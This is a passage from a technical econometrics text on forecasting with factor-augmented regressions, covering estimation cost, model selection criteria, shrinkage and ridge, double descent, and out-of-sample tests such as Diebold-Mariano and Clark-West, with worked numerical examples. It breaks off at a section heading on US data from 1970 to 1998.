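In the earlier examples, the possible one-month gain was 2 percent for a series with an R-squared of 0.1 and a factor persistence of 0.5. It rose to 6 percent with a persistence of 0.9, and to 17 percent with that persistence and an R-squared of 0.5. The table shows how much of each gain remains if the forecaster uses four factors.

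| Months of data | Cost of four factors | Relative MSE, possible gain 2% | Relative MSE, possible gain 6% | Relative MSE, possible gain 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.7% | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 120 | 3.3% | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 240 | 1.7% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 480 | 0.8% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Four factors start to improve the forecast after about 20 months of data if the possible gain is 17 percent, 63 months if it is 6 percent, and 196 months if it is 2 percent. If a single factor provides the whole gain and the forecaster knows which one it is, a quarter as much data is enough.

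In the table, both equations have the same number of own lags, but in practice factors often replace some of those lags. An AR(4) has four slopes, and an equation with one own lag and four factors has five, so the net increase is one coefficient.

Estimating the coefficients raises the mean squared forecast error more at long horizons, because the outcomes in a direct regression overlap. For the average of the next twelve months, the proportional increase is k/T multiplied by one plus twice the sum, over all lags, of the factor's autocorrelation times the error's autocorrelation. This multiplier is about 8 for a factor with a persistence of 0.9, so estimating the coefficients on four such factors from 240 months of data raises the mean squared error by 14 percent.

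In both earlier examples, the possible gain for a twelve-month average was 15 percent. The relative MSE would be 0.97 with four estimated factors and 0.88 with one. A forecaster who uses direct regressions should therefore use factors much more sparingly at twelve months than at one month.

### Why a good fit can mean a bad forecast

Suppose a factor has variance one and a true coefficient of zero, but least squares on 240 months of data estimates the coefficient at 0.1. Including the factor lowers the sum of squared residuals by 240 × 0.1², or 2.4. Over the next 240 months, it raises the sum of squared forecast errors by 2.4 on average, because it adds an error of 0.1 times the factor to each forecast.

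Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, proved that this tradeoff is one-for-one in large samples for a broad class of models. If squared errors are measured in units of the noise variance and the estimation and forecast periods are equally long, estimating k coefficients instead of knowing them improves the in-sample fit by k on average and worsens the out-of-sample fit by k on average. The expected loss also matches the gain in any particular sample. For example, if estimating four coefficients happens to improve the in-sample fit by 9 instead of the expected 4, the expected out-of-sample loss is also 9.

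The in-sample MSE is therefore too low by a fraction of about k/T, and the out-of-sample MSE is too high by the same fraction. For four factors and 240 months, the gap is about 3.3 percent, even if the economy doesn't change.

Hansen's formulas imply that a useless factor that has improved the in-sample fit by 4 units still has about a 16 percent chance of improving the forecasts over the next period.

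A useless predictor raises the MSE more when the forecaster picks it for having the best fit among many candidates. Hansen calculated that with 20 useless predictors and 100 observations, adding one at random raises the MSE by 1 percent, as the k/T rule implies. Adding the one with the best fit raises it by about 5 percent, as much as adding five at random. The k/T rule therefore applies only if the forecaster chose the factors before looking at the fit.

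Hansen also tried such a search on 131 US series. He forecast each series a year ahead from its current value and the first principal component, with coefficients estimated on data from 1960 to 1994. He then added the one predictor that most improved the fit, chosen from 260 candidates (the 130 other series and 130 further components). The table shows how this changed the MSE for the nine series he examined most closely.

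| Series | Change in MSE, 1960 to 1994 | Change in MSE, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income | −24% | +42% |
| Industrial production | −43% | +16% |
| Unemployment rate | −46% | +115% |
| Employment | −23% | +37% |
| Treasury bill rate | −12% | +56% |
| Treasury bond yield | −21% | −29% |
| Producer prices | −12% | +2% |
| Consumer prices | −5% | 0% |
| Consumption deflator | −7% | +5% |

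The extra predictor improved every in-sample fit but worsened seven of the nine forecasts. Unemployment had the largest improvement in fit and by far the largest deterioration in forecast accuracy.

Overfitting probably doesn't explain all of this. Some of the 260 candidates will fit well by luck, but luck alone is unlikely to remove almost half of the error variance over 35 years. It seems more likely that the chosen predictor really was related to unemployment before 1995 and that the relationship then changed. The k/T rule assumes constant coefficients, so it leaves out the risk of such a change.

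### Adjusted R-squared, AIC and BIC

Besides the AIC and BIC, forecasters can use adjusted R-squared, which also charges for each coefficient. If σ̂² is the average squared residual, the formulas are

adjusted R-squared = 1 − (1 − R²)(T − 1)/(T − k − 1)

AIC = T ln σ̂² + 2k

BIC = T ln σ̂² + k ln T.

With adjusted R-squared, the forecaster picks the equation with the highest value, whereas with the AIC the lowest value is best. In Hansen's result, the 2k in the AIC is the average gap between in-sample and out-of-sample fit.

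One can compare the rules by the t-statistic (the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error) that a factor needs to enter the model. The figures below are for 240 months of data, and the last row is a modified BIC for estimated factors, with 120 series in the panel.

| Rule | t-statistic needed to add one factor | Chance that a useless factor reaches it | Fall in residual variance needed to add four factors |
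|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted R-squared | 1.0 | 32% | 1.7% |
| AIC | 1.4 | 16% | 3.3% |
| BIC | 2.3 | 2% | 8.7% |
| Modified BIC | 4.1 | below 0.01% | 24% |

Adjusted R-squared penalizes extra parameters too lightly for forecasting. About a third of useless factors raise it, so a forecaster who tries ten of them should expect about three to do so.

The BIC can be too strict. Suppose four factors have a possible gain of 6 percent. With 240 months of data, they lower the residual variance by about 7.6 percent on average, which is less than the 8.7 percent that the BIC requires. The BIC would therefore usually reject the four factors as a group, although including them would lower the MSE by more than 4 percent. The AIC would usually keep them.

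The AIC does badly when the larger models have many coefficients. Hansen fitted vector autoregressions to five US interest rates using alternate months, tested them on the months in between, and then swapped the two halves. The AIC chose ten lags both times, so each equation had about 50 coefficients to estimate from only about 290 months. The BIC chose two lags in one half and one in the other. Two lags predicted the held-out half best both times.

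### Do estimated factors need a larger penalty?

All of these rules treat the factors as observed data, but the forecaster only has estimates of them. *Model Selection Criteria for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (Groen and Kapetanios, 2009) shows that when the factors are estimated, the ordinary BIC can still select redundant ones even in very large samples. An estimated factor misses part of the true one, and further principal components can pick up some of that part.

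Their remedy is to multiply the BIC's penalty on each factor by 1 + T/N. With 240 months (T) and 120 series (N), this triples the penalty. They also recommend comparing all subsets of the factors (16 subsets if there are four factors) instead of only the first factor, the first two, and so on. In Stock and Watson's data, an equation for production could then use the second factor without the first.

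In one simulation with 100 series and 200 months, a single factor drove the panel and explained 66 percent of the target's variance. The ordinary BIC selected 2.85 factors on average, and the modified BIC selected 1.08. With six true factors, the ordinary BIC selected 5.58 and the modified BIC selected 3.44. When six factors explained 20 percent of the target's variance, which is closer to an actual forecasting problem, the modified BIC selected 1.11.

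These simulations measure how often a rule finds the true number of factors, not how well the resulting model forecasts. Estimating a true factor with a small coefficient can add more forecast error than the factor removes, while including a redundant factor can do little harm. The modified BIC would also reject many useful factors. With 240 months and 120 series, four factors must lower the residual variance by 24 percent to be selected, so the criterion would usually reject even the group with a possible gain of 17 percent.

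Cheng and Hansen look at the MSE directly and conclude that forecasters need no correction. (This is Bruce Hansen, not the Hansen of the winner's curse.) They use the Mallows criterion,

average squared residual + 2σ²k/T,

which, like the AIC, adds the expected gap between in-sample and out-of-sample fit. Errors in the factors raise the MSE of the forecasts, but they also raise the average squared residual, so the criterion already includes them. Cheng and Hansen prove that as N and T grow, it gives an unbiased estimate of the one-month MSE, whatever the ratio of N to T. For longer horizons they recommend cross-validation, which predicts each month from coefficients estimated without the months around it.

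The two results are compatible because one is about finding the true factors and the other is about forecast errors. The second is more relevant to forecasting. Model selection becomes harder if the equation also includes estimated idiosyncratic components. The ordinary BIC then fails to find the true model reliably however large the sample, and the earlier corrections for estimated factors can fail too, according to *Model selection with estimated factors and idiosyncratic components*.

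### Shrinking coefficients instead of dropping them

Rather than drop a factor entirely, the forecaster can keep it in the equation and reduce its estimated coefficient toward zero, which econometricians call shrinkage.

Let τ be a factor's true coefficient divided by the standard error of its estimate. Leaving the factor out raises the MSE by a fraction of about τ²/T, and including it costs 1/T, so the two choices are equally good when τ is 1. If the forecaster multiplies the estimated coefficient by a number s between 0 and 1, the cost is

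[(1 − s)²τ² + s²]/T.

The first term is the part of the factor's effect that the forecast now misses, and the second is the remaining estimation error. The best s is τ²/(1 + τ²). When τ is 1, this halves the coefficient and also halves the sum of the two terms. The right amount of shrinkage always beats both including the factor in full and leaving it out, but it depends on τ, which the forecaster doesn't know.

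Averaging forecasts works in much the same way. If a factor is uncorrelated with the other regressors, averaging a forecast that includes it with one that doesn't halves its coefficient. Cheng and Hansen choose the weights by minimizing the Mallows criterion. With just these two forecasts, the one that includes the factor gets a weight of 1 − 1/t², where t is the factor's t-statistic. A t-statistic of 2 gives a weight of three quarters, and anything below 1 gives zero. In every setting they simulated, averaging over many models had a lower MSE than choosing a single model by AIC or BIC, though they don't prove that their weights are the best possible.

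Ridge regression applies shrinkage to the whole panel. It skips the factors and regresses the target on all 120 series at once, choosing the coefficients to minimize

sum of squared residuals + λ × sum of squared coefficients.

Ridge multiplies the estimated effect of each principal component by Tμ/(Tμ + λ), where μ is the component's eigenvalue. A larger λ therefore means more shrinkage, and components with small eigenvalues shrink much more than those with large ones.

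In the earlier panel, all 120 series have a loading of 0.4 on one factor, so the first eigenvalue is 20 and the other 119 are 0.84. With 240 months and a λ of 2,000, ridge keeps 71 percent of the first component's estimated effect and 9 percent of each of the others. The estimation error, as a fraction of the MSE, is the sum of the squares of these 120 shares divided by T. The sum is about 1.5, so the 120 coefficients add about as much estimation error as one and a half unpenalized ones, or 0.6 percent of the MSE.

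The forecast also misses some of the factor's real effect, which adds 0.5 percent to the loss if the factor has a possible gain of 6 percent. The total loss is 1.1 percent, compared with 101 percent for least squares on the same 120 series. Ridge's loss here is almost as small as that of a regression on one factor, although ridge estimates 120 coefficients. The number of parameters is a good guide to the loss only when the forecaster estimates them without restrictions.

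A principal components forecast is an extreme version of the same idea, since it keeps the first few components in full and discards the rest. Other methods select a few individual series, but *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Liberty Street Economics, 2018) reports that economic data are usually not informative enough to show which few to keep. This favors methods such as ridge and factor models, which put a little weight on every series.

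### More coefficients than months

In machine learning, models that fit their training data perfectly often predict well. Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo examine whether the same can happen in macroeconomic forecasting, where the k/T rule implies that an equation with more coefficients than months of data should be useless.

With as many coefficients as months, only one set of coefficients fits every month perfectly. Fitting all the noise in the data usually takes very large coefficients, and the forecasts are terrible. With more coefficients than months, infinitely many sets fit perfectly. The forecaster can choose the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is what ridge regression gives as λ approaches zero. The more regressors there are, the smaller the coefficients can be.

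The table shows the cost of estimation with 240 months of data when the regressors are useless, uncorrelated and equally variable.

| Number of regressors | Increase in MSE |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2% |
| 120 | 101% |
| 200 | 513% |
| 230 | 2,556% |
| 300 | 407% |
| 480 | 100% |
| 2,400 | 11% |

As regressors are added to a useful small model, the MSE may first fall, then rise to a peak when the number of coefficients equals the number of months, and then fall again. Statisticians call this pattern double descent. The second fall may not go as low as the first. In the table, 2,400 useless regressors still raise the MSE by more than five times as much as five useless regressors do.

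Adding regressors can also lose useful information. If the regressors are uncorrelated and equally variable, a perfect fit with ten times as many coefficients as months of data recovers, on average, only a tenth of each true coefficient. A factor structure avoids this problem because the useful information lies in a few strong components, which even a perfect fit estimates well, while the noise is spread over many weak ones.

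Statisticians call overfitting benign when the MSE falls to that of a forecaster who knows the coefficients. Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo show that a factor model can meet the conditions for this if there are far more series than months and the idiosyncratic variances are not too unequal. Correlation among the idiosyncratic components makes the second condition harder to meet because it concentrates the noise in fewer components. They find that FRED-MD, which has fewer series than months, is far from the required range.

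They therefore enlarge the panel artificially. They estimate a factor model and generate copies of the data that keep the same common components but replace the idiosyncratic components with new random noise. The copies contain no new information about the economy.

To trace the curve, they used 122 FRED-MD series over 798 months, with the first 399 for estimation and the rest for testing. They forecast consumer price inflation, personal income, industrial production and unemployment. Starting from an AR(1), they added all 122 principal components one at a time, and then added whole copies of the panel. The third copy took the number of coefficients past 399, the number of months used for estimation. For all four series, the MSE rose sharply near that point and then fell.

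As the number of copies grows, the forecast converges to that of a kernel ridge regression, which requires no copies and weights past months by their similarity to the present one. The similarity of months t and s is the product of each series' common components in the two months, summed over all series, and λ is the sum of the idiosyncratic variances.

This turns out to be less exotic than it sounds. Since the similarity measure is a product of factors, the forecast is still a linear function of the factors, just as in an ordinary factor-augmented autoregression. The only difference is that the factors' coefficients are smaller. If the factors are uncorrelated with the series' own lag, the method multiplies each coefficient by

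TL/(TL + λ),

where L is the sum of the factor's squared loadings. Suppose a panel of 120 series has one factor that explains 16 percent of its variance and another that explains 2.5 percent. With 120 months of data, the first keeps 96 percent of its coefficient and the second 79 percent. A model with infinitely many parameters thus amounts to a regression on a few factors with mild shrinkage, most of it on the weakest ones.

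Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo similarly think that the extra parameters help only by producing a well-behaved kernel. They compared this factor kernel with an ordinary factor model on all the FRED-MD series, re-estimating both each month on the previous 120 months. Both models used the same factors and one lag of the series being forecast, and the forecasts ran from 1969 to 2025.

The factor kernel had a lower MSE for 92 percent of the series one month ahead and for 99 percent at six and twelve months. The gains were small. At one month, the average RMSE was about 1 percent lower, or roughly 2 percent in MSE. About a third of the one-month improvements were statistically significant, as were about half of those at six and twelve months.

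In quarterly data, with only 40 quarters to estimate each equation, the average RMSE was 5 percent lower one quarter ahead. One would expect this if the benefit comes from shrinkage, because estimating each coefficient adds three times as much variance to the forecast with 40 observations as with 120.

The gains were also larger for more persistent series. Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo attribute this to the kernel's use of past periods when the economy was in a similar state. A simpler explanation for the gains at longer horizons may be that overlapping, persistent errors make a direct regression's coefficients less precise, so shrinking them helps more.

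The comparison shows that mild shrinkage improves a factor model slightly but very consistently. It doesn't include a univariate model, so it doesn't show for which series a factor model, with or without shrinkage, beats an ARMA model.

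## Comparing the two sets of forecasts out of sample

The formulas so far give the expected gain if the model is right and its coefficients stay constant. To test whether factors improve forecasts of actual series, a forecaster picks a past date, makes the forecasts each method would have produced then, and compares them with what happened.

### The procedure

Suppose the panel runs from January 1960 to December 2024.

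1. Choose the first forecast date, say December 1989. This leaves 360 months for the first estimates and 420 for the test.
2. Using only data up to that date, standardize the series, extract the factors, choose the numbers of lags and factors, and estimate both models.
3. Forecast every series at every horizon with both models, and store the forecasts.
4. Move forward one month and repeat the previous two steps, until the data run out.
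5. Subtract the forecasts from the outcomes and compute a relative MSE for each series and horizon, using the same months for both models.

With 120 series and four horizons, the comparison produces 480 relative MSEs. Storing the forecasts as well as the errors, as Chen and Wang do for a small macroeconomic comparison, lets others rescore the forecasts against revised data or a different benchmark.

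A direct twelve-month-ahead regression estimated in December 1989 can use predictors only up to December 1988, because the outcomes for later predictors were still unknown.

An earlier first forecast date gives more forecasts to compare but less data for the first estimates. The number of forecasts matters because a relative MSE is imprecise. If the univariate RMSE is 1 and the two forecasts typically differ by 0.2, the standard error of the relative MSE is about 0.05 with 60 one-month-ahead forecasts and 0.026 with 240. Even 20 years of monthly forecasts can't reliably show that a model reduces MSE by 2 percent for a single series.

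The forecaster must also choose how much past data to use each time. An expanding window uses everything since 1960, so the sample grows from 360 to 779 months. A rolling window keeps a fixed length, such as the latest 120 months, which Carriero and colleagues use in their double descent study. Rolling windows adapt faster when the economy changes, but by the k/T rule, short ones put the model with more coefficients at a disadvantage.

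The choice of estimation window can change which model forecasts better. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead from 1985 to 2004. One model was an AR(1), and the other added four lags of the Chicago Fed's activity index, a factor extracted from a panel of monthly series. The relative MSE was 1.01 with a rolling window of 67 quarters and 0.97 with an expanding window.

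### Information from the future

The comparison is fair only if every step uses data that the forecaster could have had at the time. It is easy to break this rule by extracting the factors once from the whole sample and re-estimating only the regressions. The weights used to compute the 1990 factor then depend on correlations in data up to 2024. In *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings*, Margaritella and Stauskas (2024) report that the simulation code for an earlier test by Pitarakis appears to extract the factors this way.

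If the loadings are stable, the damage is probably small. A Kalman smoother run over the whole sample causes a more serious leak, because it uses later months to estimate the factor in earlier ones. The forecaster should also re-estimate the regression on the complete factor history from each new extraction. Joining values from different extractions is unsafe because a factor's sign can flip between them.

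Ignoring publication delays can also leak information into forecasts. A share price is known at the end of the month, but most macroeconomic data for that month appear about a month later. Gonçalves, McCracken and Perron (2016), in *Tests of Equal Accuracy for Nested Models with Estimated Factors*, forecast monthly stock returns in excess of the Treasury bill rate, using all 255 combinations of eight factors from FRED-MD. When they dated the factors by the month the data described, various models beat the historical average by small but significant margins. When they dated the factors by the month the data were released, only 6 of the 255 models had a lower MSE than the historical average from 1985 to 2014, and only two of those gains were significant. The problem is less severe for a target such as payrolls, whose own latest value is also released late, because the delay then affects the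 univariate model as well.

Revisions are harder to deal with. Agencies revise past values for years, so the 1999 figures in today's file are not the ones a forecaster saw in 1999. The remedy is to use the vintage from each forecast date for the whole history, not just the last row. FRED-MD's archive begins in August 1999, so a test with its vintages can't start earlier. Tests on earlier years usually use revised data, which is why econometricians call them pseudo-out-of-sample.

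Evaluating the forecasts on revised data could favor either model. Errors in first releases partly cancel when the factor averages over 120 series, which favors the factor model in real time. But some revisions, such as new seasonal adjustments, move many series together, so they don't cancel.

The forecaster must also choose which release to treat as the outcome. Markets react to the first release, but later ones are usually closer to the truth. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero and colleagues score forecasts against data released about six months later. They also have to keep future data out of their pretrained model, which could have memorized the outcomes if it were trained on the test years. To do this, they train it first on purely artificial series and then on series simulated from models they estimate on each vintage.

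Later information can leak into the test through choices the researcher makes with hindsight, and this leak is the hardest to see. A researcher in 2024 knows which transformation made inflation easiest to forecast, which number of factors worked, and which series survived to the present. It helps to fix these choices before the test begins or to make them by an automatic rule at each date.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

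A factor model with a relative MSE of 0.97 may have beaten the univariate model by chance. Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test treats the differences u_t² − w_t² as a sample, where u_t is the error of the univariate forecast and w_t is the error of the factor forecast. The test statistic is the mean of these differences divided by its standard error. If it exceeds 1.645, we reject equal accuracy in favor of the factor model at the 5 percent level.

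For one-month forecasts, the ordinary standard error is usually adequate. At longer horizons, consecutive errors are correlated because they share most of their shocks. For example, twelve-month forecasts made in January and February have eleven months in common. The variance of the mean then depends on the autocovariances of the differences, γ_j, up to lag h − 1. With P forecasts, it is approximately

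(γ_0 + 2γ_1 + … + 2γ_{h−1}) / P.

The estimate of this sum can be negative, in which case the standard error can't be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this happens often with sample sizes common in practice. Giving smaller weights to longer lags can guarantee a positive estimate.

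### When one model contains the other

An autoregression is a factor-augmented autoregression with the factor coefficients set to zero, so the two models are nested. This causes a problem for the Diebold–Mariano test. If the factors are useless, estimating their coefficients should raise the larger model's MSE, so equal MSEs are evidence that the factors contain useful information.

Clark and West's adjustment follows from a little algebra. Let d_t be the factor forecast minus the univariate forecast, so that w_t = u_t − d_t. Squaring both sides and averaging over the test gives

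univariate MSE − factor MSE = 2 × mean of u_t d_t − mean of d_t².

If the factors are useless, the univariate error is essentially an unpredictable shock. The forecaster computed d_t before the shock occurred, so the two are uncorrelated and the mean of u_t d_t is close to zero. What remains is −d_t² on average. The factor model's MSE is therefore expected to be higher by the mean squared gap between the forecasts. Clark and West add this amount back:

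adjusted difference = univariate MSE − factor MSE + mean of d_t².

Here is the calculation for six months. The forecasts differ more than they usually would in practice, to keep the numbers simple.

| Month | u | w | d | u² − w² | d² | u² − w² + d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
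| 5 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −8 | 4 | −4 |
| Mean | | | | −0.17 | 2.50 | 2.33 |

The univariate MSE is 3.17 and the factor MSE is 3.33, a relative MSE of 1.05. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is −0.07. The adjusted difference is 2.33 with a standard error of 2.33, for a t-statistic of 1.0. Six months are too few to conclude anything, but if the same pattern repeated for 24 months, the t-statistic would be 2.1.

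The adjusted statistic is not exactly normally distributed. Clark and West argue from tabulated distributions that 1.282, the critical value for a nominal 10 percent test, gives a false positive rate between 5 and 10 percent. In 48 simulated settings with useless predictors, the median false positive rate was 8 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for the unadjusted test. When they simulated GDP growth with a useful activity index, using 80 quarters for estimation and 40 rolling-window forecasts, the adjusted test detected the index's predictive value in 96 percent of samples and the unadjusted test in 54 percent.

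The adjusted test is more powerful because a useful factor both lowers the MSE and increases the adjustment, which is the mean squared gap between the two forecasts. Suppose a factor with known coefficients lowers the MSE by 4 percent. The mean squared gap is then also 4 percent of the univariate MSE, so the adjusted difference is 8 percent, with almost the same standard error. With 240 one-month forecasts, the expected t-statistic rises from about 1.6 to 3.0.

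The approximation is worse at long horizons. In simulations of twelve-month forecasts, with 120 months for estimation and 120 for evaluating the forecasts, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 10 percent had an actual rate of 19 percent. A bootstrap, which simulates many samples from the smaller model to find the critical value, reduced the rate to 11 percent.

A factor model can produce a significant Clark–West test result and still forecast worse than an AR model, because the test is evidence about the true coefficients, whereas the relative MSE measures how well the estimated model performed. In the GDP comparison with a rolling window, the MSE was 3.89 for the AR(1) and 3.93 with the activity index, yet the test's adjusted t-statistic was 2.07. The index probably does help predict GDP growth, but over those 20 years, errors in estimating the larger model's coefficients slightly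 outweighed the benefit.

The adjustment also requires the larger model to contain the benchmark. An autoregression with factors does not contain an ARMA(1,1), although both may reduce to the same autoregression. If they do, their forecast errors become identical in large samples, and the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic both approach zero. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a random perturbation to each, so the forecaster doesn't have to test first whether the models coincide.

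Data revisions are a separate difficulty because the standard theory assumes that past values never change. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data*, derive versions of the tests that account for revisions. In their simulations, these versions worked reasonably well in most circumstances.

### Testing with estimated factors

Clark and West treat the extra predictors as observed, but the forecaster re-estimates the factors at each date. Gonçalves and colleagues proved that, for one-month forecasts, this re-estimation does not affect two closely related tests in large samples, provided the square root of T is small relative to N. Existing tables of critical values therefore remain valid.

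The simulations compared an AR(1) with an AR(1) plus one factor. With at least 50 series or 100 periods, false positive rates were nearly the same whether the factor was estimated or known. A useful factor was slightly harder to detect when it had to be estimated. With 50 series and 50 periods, a test based on mean squared errors detected an estimated factor in 40.3 percent of samples and a known factor in 41.7 percent.

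That proof assumes strong factors, which affect a substantial share of the panel. Margaritella and Stauskas extend a different set of tests to weaker factors, provided that the sum of a factor's squared loadings grows faster than the square root of the number of series. A factor that affects about 11 of 120 series is roughly at this boundary.

Their tests use standard normal critical values, even though the models are nested. Under the null hypothesis, the two models' errors converge, so the difference between their MSEs has almost no variance. The tests avoid this problem by averaging the two models' errors over different parts of the test period, or with different weights.

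Margaritella and Stauskas applied four such tests to one-month forecasts of 14 FRED-MD series, comparing an AR(1) with the same model plus about seven factors. The table below gives some of the p-values, and the headings of its last three columns show which part of the test period each model's MSE comes from.

| Series | Encompassing test | Univariate: all; factors: first 65% | Univariate: first 80–100%; factors: first 60% | Univariate: first 60%; factors: first 80–100% |
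|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.628 |
| Industrial production | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.919 |
| Consumer prices | 0.004 | 0.029 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Housing starts | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| Real consumption | 0.168 | 0.112 | 0.510 | 0.219 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.985 | 0.000 |
| Treasury bill rate minus federal funds rate | 0.986 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.000 |

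Every series except real consumption has at least one p-value below 0.05, and Margaritella and Stauskas call the results overwhelmingly significant. But with four tests per series, at least one false positive is fairly likely, and the chance would be 19 percent if the tests were independent.

The pattern of the p-values is a bigger concern, because the last test contradicts the other three for most series. A change in volatility could produce this pattern. If both models made identical errors, with a variance of 1 in the first 60 percent of the test period and 2 afterwards, the univariate MSE over the whole period would be 1.40 and the factor MSE over the first 65 percent would be 1.08. The factors would then appear to reduce the MSE by 23 percent. The encompassing test also gives later months more weight on the univariate side. The last test has the opposite bias, so it favors the factors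 when volatility falls.

The data run to 2024, so the pandemic comes late in the test period. Although Margaritella and Stauskas removed outliers, the results for output and unemployment may partly reflect greater volatility in the later years. The factors may well help with these series, but a Clark–West test would be better evidence because it compares both models over the same months.

### Encompassing and combination

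Instead of choosing between the forecasts, the forecaster can combine them. Let α be the weight on the factor forecast:

outcome = α × factor forecast + (1 − α) × univariate forecast + error.

Subtracting the univariate forecast from both sides leaves u_t = αd_t + error, so the least-squares estimate of α is the mean of u_t d_t divided by the mean of d_t². If α is 0, the univariate forecast encompasses the factor forecast, meaning that the factor forecast adds nothing to it. If α is 1, the reverse holds. A value near 0.5 means that the two forecasts should get about equal weight.

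The same α connects the earlier measures:

adjusted difference = 2α × mean of d_t²

univariate MSE − factor MSE = (2α − 1) × mean of d_t².

The Clark–West test therefore tests whether α is above 0, while the factor model has the lower MSE only if α is above 0.5. If α is between 0 and 0.5, the factor forecast has the higher MSE, but combining it with the ARMA forecast still improves on the ARMA forecast alone.

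In the six-month example, α is 0.47. The average of the two forecasts has errors of 1.5, −1.5, 2, 1, −1.5 and 2, which give an MSE of 2.63. This is 17 percent below the univariate MSE and 21 percent below the factor MSE. In general, the MSE of the average is

(univariate MSE + factor MSE)/2 − (mean of d_t²)/4.

Averaging helps because the two forecasts often miss in different directions. The factor forecast was much closer in month 3, but in month 4 it missed by 2 while the univariate forecast was exactly right.

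This formula can also be applied to Clark and West's published results. In the rolling GDP comparison, the mean of d_t² was 1.09, so α is about 0.48 and the average of the two forecasts would have had an MSE of 3.64. That is 6 percent below the AR(1)'s MSE, although the factor model on its own was no better than the AR(1). In their forecasts of monthly stock returns from the dividend-price ratio, α was about 0.01, and averaging would have raised the MSE from 18.92 to 19.08.

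Estimates of α from past errors are imprecise. If the mean of d_t² is 4 percent of the MSE, the standard error of α is 0.65 with 60 past forecasts and 0.32 with 240. Estimating α from P past forecasts raises the MSE by a fraction 1/P, or 1.7 percent with 60 forecasts. Equal weights raise it by at most 1 percent for any true α between 0 and 1. The simple average is therefore preferable with less than about eight years of monthly forecasts.

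### Judging 120 series at once

The mean of the relative MSEs is a poor summary because one very large value can dominate it. If the factor model has a relative MSE of 0.97 for 119 series and 5 for the last, the mean is 1.004. The median is 0.97, but it doesn't reflect the series with the large error, so a good table also includes the smallest and largest values.

Another common summary is the share of series with a relative MSE below 1. If the factors were useless, this share would usually be below half, because the larger model would then have the higher expected MSE. A share of 70 percent is encouraging, but the 84 improvements aren't independent, because dozens of series may improve together if the factors happen to predict one recession well.

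If the factors are useless, testing all 120 series at the 5 percent level produces six false positives on average. With independent tests, the standard deviation of this number is 2.4, so 15 significant results would be strong evidence that the factors help. If the test statistics have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 8.5, and 15 significant results would be unremarkable.

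The strictest remedy is to divide the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests, which raises the critical value from 1.645 to about 3.3 and misses many real gains. Benjamini and Hochberg's less strict procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5 percent. If 30 of the 120 series have p-values below 0.0125, for example, it counts at least those 30 as significant. The limit holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation.

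The same caution applies to a search over models. Gonçalves and colleagues warn that the significance markers for their best models don't account for the 255 comparisons made to find them. If all 255 models were useless, about 13 would still appear significant at the 5 percent level on average.

A forecaster might instead use whichever model did better in the past for each series. Suppose the factor model's true relative MSE is 0.98 for half of the series and 1.02 for the other half. Suppose also that the two forecasts differ by 0.2 times the univariate RMSE and the past test covers 60 months, so each estimated relative MSE has a standard error of about 0.05. The forecaster would then pick the better model only about 66 percent of the time.

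| Method | Average relative MSE |
|---|---|
| Past winners, in the test that selected them | 0.978 |
| Past winners, on new data | 0.997 |
| The truly better model for each series | 0.990 |
| Simple average of the two forecasts | 0.990 |

When we choose for each series the model that forecast better in a past test, nearly all of the apparent gain disappears on new data. Averaging the two forecasts does as well as perfect selection in this example and requires no past test. Choosing between the models becomes worthwhile when their accuracy differs greatly or the test is long, provided that the better model stays the same.

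### Pandemic months

In April 2020, US payroll employment fell by about 14 percent. If a model's usual error is 0.2 percentage points, missing that drop adds as much to the sum of squared errors as 4,900 ordinary months.

No model that used only earlier monthly data could have predicted the April collapse, so April adds about the same amount to both MSEs and moves their ratio toward 1. May can move the ratio away from 1. Suppose the univariate model, extrapolating from April, predicts a further fall of 7 percent and the factor model predicts a fall of 5 percent. Employment actually rose by about 2 percent, so the errors are 9 and 7 percentage points. If the models are equally accurate in 420 ordinary months and both miss April by 14 points, the relative MSE is 0.89, and the factor model's entire gain comes from May.

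A study should report results with and without the worst months, and exclude the same months for both models. For forecasts of twelve-month growth, removing one month means removing all twelve forecasts that include it.

Extreme values also affect estimation. In 60 years of data, one fall of 14 percent raises the standard deviation of payroll growth from 0.2 to about 0.56. Standardization then makes ordinary movements look much smaller, and the first factor may mostly describe the spring of 2020. One solution is to treat extreme values as missing and let the EM algorithm fill them in. This doesn't use hindsight if the rule for identifying them relies only on data available at the forecast date. Anyone forecasting in June 2020, for example, could see that April was abnormal.

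Excluding April 2020 as an outcome is a different decision, because nobody could have excluded it in advance. The test then measures accuracy in ordinary times. That suits a forecaster who would replace the model with judgment in a crisis, but not one who would have used it to forecast the speed of the recovery.

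## The gains found in US data up to 1998 and what became of them

Factor forecasts became popular largely because they beat univariate autoregressions by wide margins in Stock and Watson's 2002 study. Tests that separate the years before and after the mid-1980s show that most of the gain came from the earlier years.

### Eight series, 1970 to 1998

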